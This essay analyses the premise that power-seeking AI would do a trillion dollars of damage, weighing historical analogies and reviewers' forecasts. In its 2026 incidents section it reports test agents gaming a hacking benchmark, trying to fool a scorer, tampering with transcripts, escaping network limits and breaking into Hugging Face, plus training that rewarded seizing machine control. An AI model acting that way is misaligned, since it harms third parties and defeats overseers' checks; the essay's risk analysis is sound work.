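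This reply is weaker against systems with short-term or easily satisfied aims, since they have little reason to wait for a better opportunity. Carlsmith also acknowledges that people can get better at detecting misbehavior. And postponed power-seeking does no damage in the meantime, so a system that behaves well until 2071 contributes nothing to the high-impact premise. However, Carlsmith suggests that a system that has cooperated for years might stop if other misaligned systems disrupted society enough to make seizing power less risky. A moderate crisis could then become a much larger one.

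Finally, some organizations may deploy such systems even when everyone understands the danger. Carlsmith finds it plausible that all reasonably cautious organizations will know that existing systems would seek power in some realistic situations, and that others will use them anyway. The cautious organizations then spend more or accept worse performance for the sake of safety, while their competitors don't. Defenders have the same problem, because the safer systems they use to catch misaligned ones may be less capable.

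### Nuclear power, cloning, climate and Covid

Both sides appeal to history. Soares and Carlsmith argued specifically about disasters that do a trillion dollars or more in damage. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon. He expected this to lead to research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centers. The reaction to such a disaster matters for the disempowerment premise, but the high-impact premise would already be true by then. To assess that premise, we need to know how people react to much smaller failures.

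Nuclear power is the optimists' most useful example. According to Carlsmith, high-profile accidents helped cause large reductions in its use in countries such as the United States, possibly larger than was good for them. He describes this, like his remarks on cloning, as his current impression of the history. The industry had money and governments behind it, as AI does, and the public still turned against it. But a reactor is a large building that inspectors can visit, and it can't copy itself. A country that gives up reactors can also get its electricity in other ways, while one that gives up advanced AI might fear being outwitted by a neighbor's systems.

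The timing of the accidents is also less comforting than the eventual reaction. Three Mile Island gave the world a clear warning in 1979, but American caution did not protect the Soviet Union, where Chernobyl exploded seven years later. By the figure Carlsmith uses, Chernobyl cost about $770 billion, so one badly run plant came most of the way to a trillion-dollar threshold.

Carlsmith also says that in 1950 he would probably have predicted more use and wider spread of nuclear weapons by 2021 than actually occurred. This example is useful because governments badly wanted the weapons. But governments that used them could expect retaliation, and unused weapons earned no profit, whereas a company that deploys an APS system expects to benefit from using it every day.

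Human cloning shows that people sometimes leave a technology alone mainly for ethical reasons. But they gave up much less than they would by forgoing systems that can do science and run businesses. Under premise 2, there are strong incentives to build APS systems, so we should expect less restraint than with cloning.

Climate change is Carlsmith's main example on the other side. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached senior levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, emissions were still a growing problem. As with AI, many organizations profit from an activity whose harms fall on others, and some deny the danger. But each emitter contributes little and the harm comes slowly, while the harm from an AI system could be immediate, direct and easy to trace. An anonymous reviewer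 of the report, a software engineer on an AI research team, called the comparison misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems.

That objection is good if governments can regulate the builders, but weaker if a few companies build the systems and thousands of others deploy them, because each deployer makes its own decisions about access and monitoring. Carlsmith also expects the number of builders to grow.

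Soares calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted that the world would waste it, and that governments would fail to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious in order to study them. He thinks this research has doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it, whereas AI has huge benefits and rich companies behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling. One weakness is that people still dispute whether laboratory research contributed to the pandemic. If an AI system robbed a bank, there would be much less doubt about which technology to blame.

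The same pandemic also supplies evidence for the optimists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his review for Open Philanthropy, noted that officials suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, although he thought a country that did so could have sped up vaccines by six months or more and gained a huge advantage. He concluded that societies are far too cautious about new technology, even under strong competitive pressure.

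Soares and Aschenbrenner may both be right. Officials can be very strict with a product that has a known maker, identifiable victims and a regulator with the power to suspend it, but they are much less strict about a small chance of an enormous disaster that hasn't happened yet. An AI purchasing agent that steals from its owners resembles the vaccine, provided that some regulator can suspend it. A system that has behaved perfectly but might be waiting for an opportunity is more like gain-of-function research. The historical evidence therefore supports a fair amount of optimism that officials would respond well to visible, repeated failures, but very little optimism about a large failure with no smaller ones before it.

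### The best case for correction

The anonymous software engineer gave the high-impact premise 10%, and expected warning shots and feedback loops to prevent failures on that scale. Much of the history above can support such a low figure. Early systems fail clumsily, and the victims know whose product harmed them. Regulators have a limited number of builders to watch, and the public overreacts to new technology more often than it underreacts. The engineer also suggested that developers may need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they can make them much more capable. This idea is attractive, but it is mainly a reason to doubt premise 3.

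Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed account of how people might stop a misaligned system. He sees society as a collection of badly behaved individuals, companies and nations that keep one another in check. Amazon, for example, has great power and its own interests, but competition and law direct it more or less toward useful ends. A misaligned AI system would likewise face many other actors, including AI systems that specialize in defending computers. It would also need a lot of computing power, which governments can physically control. He suggests they could use the navy to intercept chip shipments, or missiles to destroy data centers.

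In his replies, Carlsmith accepts that competition between AI systems would help, but he doubts it would be enough to protect people. Competition among humans, for example, has done little to protect chimpanzees. People could try to use one misaligned system to fight another, but they would have to control the one they were using, and they would be tempted to give it more resources to make sure it won. As for chips, a trained system may not need many, because running a system takes far less computing power than training it.

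Aschenbrenner's answers also show that someone can be optimistic about correction and still expect enormous damage. He accepted Carlsmith's 65% for the high-impact premise, saying that damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible. He was optimistic that such a disaster could be kept from becoming a takeover. Some of his remedies could even help make the high-impact premise true, because if governments have to bomb data centers and cut off the world's supply of chips to stop a system, the cost of doing so is part of the damage.

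In his replies, Carlsmith suggests that people might also tolerate some seizures of power short of a takeover, whereas he suspects Aschenbrenner assumes they will reverse them all. A system that copies itself to the internet and quietly makes money, or that gets a company to do its bidding, might become one of the many problems the world puts up with. People may decide that getting rid of it isn't worth the effort, as they do with a good deal of ordinary crime, and no single failure would force governments to act.

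### What would tell the two sides apart

Counting incidents won't settle the disagreement, because optimists and pessimists both expect failures to become rarer. Optimists think developers will have fixed the problem, while pessimists think more capable systems will make fewer mistakes. A falling count is good news only if separate evidence shows that people can detect hidden misbehavior.

Researchers could get some of that evidence by experiment. One team would train a system to have a hidden objective, and another would try to find it. If the second team kept succeeding as the systems became more capable, Carlsmith's worry about misleading silence would be much weaker. Researchers could also check whether a repair changes more than the behavior that prompted it. For example, after a developer trains a system not to lie about its expenses, researchers could test whether it still lies about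 something the training didn't cover when it has good reason to think nobody will find out. Honesty in this test would be evidence for the optimists' view.

Evidence about institutions has to come from real failures. It would favor the optimists if even the least cautious companies changed their practices after an incident at another company, and the pessimists if only the company involved reacted or if competitors used its pause to catch up. Both sides expect inexpensive steps such as statements of concern and new safety policies, but only the optimists expect companies to keep giving up large profits, or governments to make them do so, after the publicity has faded. The responses to the agent incidents of 2026 are an early chance to look for such sacrifices. Speed also matters, because a response that takes three years may be adequate for a slowly changing technology but useless for one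 that produces a much more capable system every six months.

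## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organizations without anyone asking them to. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, so these incidents don't make the high-impact premise true. But they provide a record, which Carlsmith didn't have in 2021, of what capable agents did when they had both a reason and a chance to exceed their instructions, and of how people responded.

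### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

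OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the models could hack without being held back by them. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

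Most of what we know comes from OpenAI's technical report and from an outside investigation that the company allowed. For that investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

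The trouble started with tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents began asking one another for help on an improvised message board, and these 198 tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

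Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face, and on July 11 they broke into the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. They copied four private code repositories, took other internal data and gained administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure.

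The agents feared a scorer that would check their transcripts. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI wasn't checking them, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI began investigating on July 19, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and only connected those agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

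### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
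| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, but they also concluded from their wider reading that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials illustrate instrumental convergence. Access to more computers was useful for almost any plan to beat the test, so agents with different tasks sought it. Their conduct also fits the definition of misaligned power-seeking, since they actively gained access that nobody meant them to have. When OpenAI cleaned up its own systems, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

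But they sought this power for a narrow purpose. One of the most influential agents hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the programs it had to attack for the test. When other agents found no connection, it seems to have lost interest, though its transcript ends soon afterward. Wijk and colleagues describe no plan to make money or to keep control of Hugging Face after the test.

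The narrow purpose is only partly reassuring for the high-impact premise. An agent that wanted only a passing score helped break into a company, so we can't assume that an agent with a small goal will do only small harm. But such an agent has little reason to continue once it has its score, whereas an agent seeking lasting control has a reason to resist people for as long as it can. Narrow intrusions could be expensive, but doing a trillion dollars of damage would take a great many of them or a very unlucky choice of target.

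Some agents gave up their own chances for the group by volunteering for experiments that could crash their runs, because the results would help others cheat. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". This behavior fits instrumental convergence, in which survival matters only as a means to something else, but not the picture of AI systems that cling to their existence. Several of the volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose.

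The attack also gives some support to Carlsmith's point about copies of a system behaving alike. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Shared training could explain this, but so could peer pressure, since the agents were reading one another's messages. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because its peers were doing it.

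The agents had some inhibitions. Many recognized that the attack was out of bounds, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Reluctance to destroy things can greatly reduce the damage, because wiping a company's servers usually costs it far more than copying its files. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

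At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% did so in small tests. They were trying to fool the scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and what they found was weak. This is good news for anyone who hopes to catch misaligned systems by reading their reasoning, but the investigators had too much text to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

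People at Hugging Face formed a similar impression from their own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

### Bad objectives or a bad test?

An optimist could blame the whole incident on how the test was set up. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, let some of them run for days, removed safeguards and connected them all to a shared service. The company calls this a rare combination of events. In preliminary experiments, it found that using the software and instructions from one of its commercial products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level in the test.

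These conditions better explain how the agents were able to act as they did than why they did so. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of behavior became more common over part of one training run.

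Garfinkel doubted that people would keep rewarding worse and worse conduct. OpenAI's training shows how some of this can happen without anyone choosing it. The agents earned rewards for finished tasks, and OpenAI discovered only afterward how they had finished some of them. Changing the time on a post is still far less serious than seizing payment networks, and Garfinkel could reasonably reply that people would notice the steps in between. But people noticed the steps the agents had already taken only after the attack on Hugging Face led them to look.

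Agents will also face impossible tasks outside tests. For example, a company might unknowingly ask an agent to recover a file that no longer exists. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent given an impossible task breaks into other systems 10% of the time under test conditions and 0.1% of the time with commercial safeguards. A million such tasks would still lead to about 1,000 break-ins with the safeguards in place. Ordinary office work gives an agent fewer ideas about hacking than a hacking test does, but large-scale use can quickly offset a hundredfold reduction in the break-in rate.

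The agents were being tested, but they still seem to count as deployed under premise 4 because they escaped. They less clearly qualify as APS systems. They planned over several days and were very good at hacking, but they misunderstood their own situation so badly that they attacked a company because of a check that nobody was making.

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues put a dollar figure on the damage. If the attack cost $100 million, which would be a lot for an intrusion that shut down no major service, it would take 10,000 such attacks to reach the trillion-dollar threshold. The agents' narrow aims, Hugging Face's defenders and the unexplained stop on July 12 all limited the harm. OpenAI's monitoring didn't limit it, because the attack was over before the company knew about it.

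### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The setup may explain much more of the behavior in this case. If a model attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise, it is doing what its testers asked, and the testers made the mistake. If it realizes that the target is real and continues, its objectives are at least part of the problem. In either case, the damage from the three break-ins would have to average more than $300 billion each to total a trillion dollars.

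The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. An unsanctioned action can be much less serious than an intrusion, and it need not involve seeking power. The figure is useful mainly because the institute counted all the runs. News reports cover only failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents stay within bounds. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards.

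In another case, an OpenAI agent got past controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). There was no sign that the files included patient records. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists the case among intrusions during training or evaluation, along with one in which an agent altered another organization's database.

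Simple incompetence doesn't easily explain how an agent gets past a control, but reading files gives it little power unless it can use what they contain. The agent's behavior looks more like cutting corners to finish a task than building up influence. The report includes no damage estimate, and it's hard to see how the damage could have been large. Luck probably limited the harm as much as anything else did, since the agent had reached a statistics site rather than one used to pay claims.

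Other incidents may not involve misaligned objectives. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data (Townsend 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). If a criminal told the agent to do this, the breach was misuse and doesn't count toward the premise.

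David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, said on CNN that more than 30 types of AI agents had broken into a customer's systems, stolen data and locked the company's files for ransom within 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified his account. Ransomware usually has a person behind it who wants money, so this was probably misuse too. If the account is accurate, it is still evidence about opportunity, because a misaligned agent working that fast could also finish before anyone noticed.

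Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident and fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases. So outsiders can't tell whether a bad objective or a bad setup caused most of the incidents.

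The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even if 100 organizations had each lost $10 million, the total would be $1 billion, or a thousandth of the threshold.

### What people did with the warnings

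Small failures like these are the warning shots that Carlsmith expected, and OpenAI at first responded badly to them. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. | It went on running agents with access to the same service. |
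| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashed the shared service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. | It shut the service down, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face. | It stopped ExploitGym, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. |
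| September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access. | It paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. |

The July repairs illustrate Carlsmith's worry that people will fix only the behavior they have noticed. OpenAI closed the route that the agents had been using and wiped their messages. But it had trained the research model while agents could use a message board, and the model still tended to look for one. The day after the tests restarted, agents found another way to communicate. Leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't yet understood that the agents were working together.

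OpenAI gave up more in its later responses. In August it paused training of its powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which by its own estimate takes about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. If OpenAI keeps this monitoring up, that will be better evidence of lasting correction than any of the pauses, which end within weeks, because the company will have to keep paying for it after the publicity has faded.

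When training resumed on October 1, OpenAI's most advanced models no longer had access to the live internet and practiced on stored copies of web pages instead. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as saying that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and security. This prevents a class of accidents during training but makes the training somewhat less realistic. It doesn't directly prevent accidents once customers connect the same models to the internet.

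Before resuming training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defenses. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It also said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That doesn't rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

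Other companies reacted too. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, led more than 100 organizations in forming an alliance to develop shared security standards for agents. OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, but the US president refused to slow AI development.

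On a hopeful reading, these events show correction working. In June, OpenAI wouldn't stop a single test. By September, it stopped training its best models after a much smaller incident, which it caught itself instead of learning about it from a victim's blog post. Shelving a product also means giving up revenue. All this followed incidents that, as far as anyone knows, cost a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars. People would presumably do much more after a failure that cost $10 billion.

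A pessimist can see in the same months a world getting used to its warnings. Every pause ended within weeks, and the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, while their competitors were still working. By December OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. The accord is not binding on anyone. The median delay before disclosure is 70 days, so the public often hears about the previous quarter's models.

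The evidence supports the hopeful reading better where the failure was visible and the company responsible had a reputation to protect. OpenAI made real sacrifices to change its practices, and Anthropic also paused work. There is much less evidence about the least cautious developers, who matter most to the high-impact premise. A voluntary accord does little to constrain a company that doesn't want to sign it, and without pressure from the US government, such a company has few reasons to change.

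The short pauses are weaker evidence for pessimism than they look. If the repairs were good, 11 days may have been long enough, and a longer pause would have shown only that the work was slow. Outsiders have no way to find out whether the repairs were good. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, with access to the models, complete transcripts, staff and training data. Wijk and colleagues had only part of this access. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away, and their agreement with the company excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

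## Why the reviewers' answers ran from 10% to 95%

Carlsmith's reviewers had all answered by 2023, so none could take the incidents of 2026 into account. They had read the same report and answered the same question, yet they gave the high-impact premise probabilities from 10% to 95%. This is partly because they disagreed about how AI systems and people would behave. But they also had to suppose that three earlier premises were true, and they didn't all understand those premises in the same way. Readers will therefore often be wrong if they judge how alarmed a reviewer was by how high the answer is.

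### How Open Philanthropy collected the answers

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers a form that summarized each part of the report, asked whether they found it persuasive, and asked for a rough probability for each premise. It said that short answers were fine and that it wanted only "a loose sense" of their views. A footnote explained one way to understand these probabilities. Suppose you can choose between winning $10,000 if a claim turns out to be true and winning $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If you would rather bet on the die, you think the claim is less than 10% likely. For the high-impact premise, the bet must also be called off unless premises 1 to 3 come true.

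Open Philanthropy passed the answers to Carlsmith, who wrote replies into some of them and then published the twelve reviews he had permission to share. Besides Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Nanda, Soares and Thorstad, the reviewers include the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, and the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The other two are a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2). An economist who studies AI also reviewed the report but declined to have the review published.

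| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Anonymous 2 | no answer | above 80% | far below 1% | below 0.001% |
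| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Soares | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | (merged) | above 77% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |

Soares used the three-premise version of the argument, so he gave no separate answer for premise 4. But he put the probability that premises 4, 5 and 6 all come true at 95%, which implies a probability of at least 95% for premise 4 under the conditions he assumed.

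The median of the other eleven answers is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's own figure. The match does little to confirm his figure, because the middle answer is Aschenbrenner's, and he wrote that he would "accept Joe's 65% probability". Without him, the median of the remaining ten is 71.5%. The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's numbers before giving theirs, which may have influenced them. Four gave premise 2 the same 80% that he did, though 80% is a round number that they might have picked anyway.

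The group is also small, so adding or removing one or two people can move the median by several points. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and Garfinkel had already read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith, so his answers aren't a fresh reaction to the argument. It would be a mistake to treat 65% as the view of AI researchers or of experts in general.

### The reasons they gave

The form had no question about why reviewers chose their probability for premise 4, only one about whether Carlsmith's discussion of correction as a whole was persuasive. Reviewers gave their probabilities for premises 4 and 5 one after the other, following a summary of that discussion. The summary was mainly about whether power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, so reviewers reached the question about a trillion dollars of damage just after reading about a much worse outcome.

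Aschenbrenner is one of the few reviewers who gave a reason for this number, and his reason concerns capability. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he found damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, because a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. If a small group with ordinary tools can do great harm, an APS system probably can too. But terrorists want to do damage, while a power-seeking system would usually do it in pursuit of another goal, so the comparison doesn't show how often such a system would have a reason to do harm on that scale.

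Anonymous 1's 10% depends on opportunity, since this reviewer expected warning shots and corrective feedback loops to prevent failures of this size. Soares's 95% also depends partly on opportunity, because he expects the world to respond so incompetently that we could fail even if alignment were not especially hard. His argument about the narrow band between a trillion dollars of damage and a takeover also concerns capability, but it mainly explains why he wouldn't expect useful warnings on that scale.

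Garfinkel wrote "50%" without an explanation. For Tarsney's 40%, Carlsmith's published summary table records only that Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, which restates the number without explaining it. The table lists general objections from Thorstad, Nanda, Levinstein, Anonymous 2, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wallace, but it doesn't connect any of these objections to the reviewers' answers on premise 4.

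Inferring the missing reasons from those general objections can easily lead to mistakes. Aschenbrenner's optimism about correction, for example, lowered his answer for premise 5 but not for premise 4. Levinstein objected that humans aren't especially power-seeking and that the report gave too little attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems. Both objections seem to support a low answer, but he gave 80%.

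Lifland's objection to the report's framing comes closest to a general argument for high answers. He thinks that asking how a catastrophe might happen leads people to imagine one dangerous system, or one group of them, and estimate its chance of success. He would rather ask how likely we are to reach a state in which *no* organization deploys such a system. He compares this to board games, where good players look for positions they can expect to win from, instead of only avoiding bad moves. If a safe state is hard to reach, very high probabilities of failure may be justified, even though they feel overconfident.

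Carlsmith agreed that such a state is necessary and that he could have emphasized it more. But he thought a broader focus on good outcomes would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned systems. Lifland's point is a useful check on premise 4, which is about "some" systems. An assessor who has pictured one company with one system should also consider all the others. But the argument doesn't establish Lifland's 90%, since the number of organizations matters less if they learn from one another's failures.

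Neither Carlsmith's table nor the two reviews above cite AI systems' motivation as a reason for a premise 4 number. Garfinkel had many doubts about motivation, but they are mostly reflected in his 15% for premise 3. Thorstad also wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence. For premise 4, the form asked reviewers to assume that systems with some tendency to seek power would be hard to avoid.

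### High answers from people who aren't worried

Reviewers who thought catastrophe more likely overall tended to give premise 4 higher numbers, but only loosely. The correlation between the eleven reviewers' rankings on the two questions is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few people, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

Wallace gave the highest separate answer, 95%, but put the overall risk at only 2%. He gave a 10% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070, and gave the next two premises 80% and 30%. These figures imply a 2.4% chance that premises 1 to 3 are all true. His 95% applies only if they are, so his answers imply a probability of about 2.3% that AI power-seeking will do a trillion dollars of damage.

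Anonymous 1 gave premise 4 the lowest probability, 10%, but gave premises 1 to 3 a combined probability of 36%. Multiplying these gives a 3.6% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which is higher than the estimate from the reviewer who gave premise 4 the highest probability, 95%.

At least one of Wallace's doubts applies to an earlier premise, premise 3. According to Carlsmith's table, he suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. If premise 3 is true anyway, people have probably learned to build very capable systems without learning to control their goals, and it would make sense to expect a lot of trouble. We don't know that Wallace reasoned this way, but his numbers fit this reasoning and are consistent with each other.

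Premise 5 depends on premise 4 in the same way. The next table applies several reviewers' answers to 100 imagined futures in which premises 1 to 3 are all true.

| | Futures with a trillion dollars of damage | Of these, humanity is disempowered | Of these, people keep or regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 26 | 39 |
| Lifland | 90 | 72 | 18 |
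| Wallace | 95 | 71 | 24 |

Anonymous 1's 90% for premise 5 applies only to the ten futures in which the warning shots and feedback loops this reviewer relied on have already failed, so it is less pessimistic than it looks. If people fail to stop a problem before it costs a trillion dollars, it is reasonable to think they will probably fail to stop it afterward.

Aschenbrenner expects people to succeed later. He and Anonymous 1 are far apart on premise 4, at 65% and 10%, but close on disempowerment, with 13 futures and 9. Both are optimistic about correction, and they differ mainly over whether it would come before or after an enormous disaster, which matters a great deal for premise 4.

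### Thorstad and the nearly impossible world

Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%. To estimate the probability of premise 4, he had to suppose that he was wrong about something he considered almost certain, and then judge what else would be true. His estimate applies only if premises 1 to 3 are all true, and his answers imply a 0.015% chance of that.

A probability of this kind can be very unstable. Take an invented assessor who also gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and sees only two ways for it to be true. There is a 0.08% chance that systems will be prone to small, scattered grabs for power, which would add up to a trillion dollars of damage 15% of the time. There is also a 0.02% chance that they will have large hidden ambitions, which would do so 90% of the time. The assessor's answer for premise 4 is then

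(0.08 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.90) / 0.10 = 30%.

If the assessor raises the chance of hidden ambitions from 0.02% to 0.06%, the probability of premise 3 rises only from 0.1% to 0.14%. But the answer for premise 4 rises to 47%, because hidden ambitions now account for a much larger share of the probability of premise 3.

A reviewer also has very little reason to work hard on such an answer. If Thorstad had said 95% instead of 30%, his overall probability of catastrophe would have risen from 0.00002% to about 0.00007%. His 30% is a legitimate answer to the question, but an assessor who thinks premise 3 has a fair chance of being true shouldn't give it much weight, because Thorstad was describing the strange world that would remain if his own view turned out to be wrong. That assessor needs to know what would happen in the kind of world where premise 3 is likely.

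Anyone who doubts premise 3 has this problem to some extent. Garfinkel gave premise 3 a probability of 15%, so to assess premise 4 he had to imagine that he was wrong about something fairly important. Anonymous 2 gave no answer for premise 3, so we can't tell what kind of world they had in mind when they answered "above 80%" for premise 4.

### The superforecasters

In a second project, 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the report. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for this work and for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence would arrive and whether it would cause a catastrophe.

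The 21 superforecasters first answered alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their judgments. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith published both sets of results in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

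| Median answers | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's reviewers | 57.5% | 65% | 50% |
| Superforecasters, working alone | 50% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Superforecasters, final round | 58% | 25% | 5% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% |

The superforecasters' final answer for premise 3 is almost the same as the reviewers' median, and higher than Carlsmith's. The two groups disagree about premise 4. Of the 21 superforecasters who first answered alone, only two gave it 65% or more, compared with six of the eleven reviewers. Seven of the 21 gave it less than 10%.

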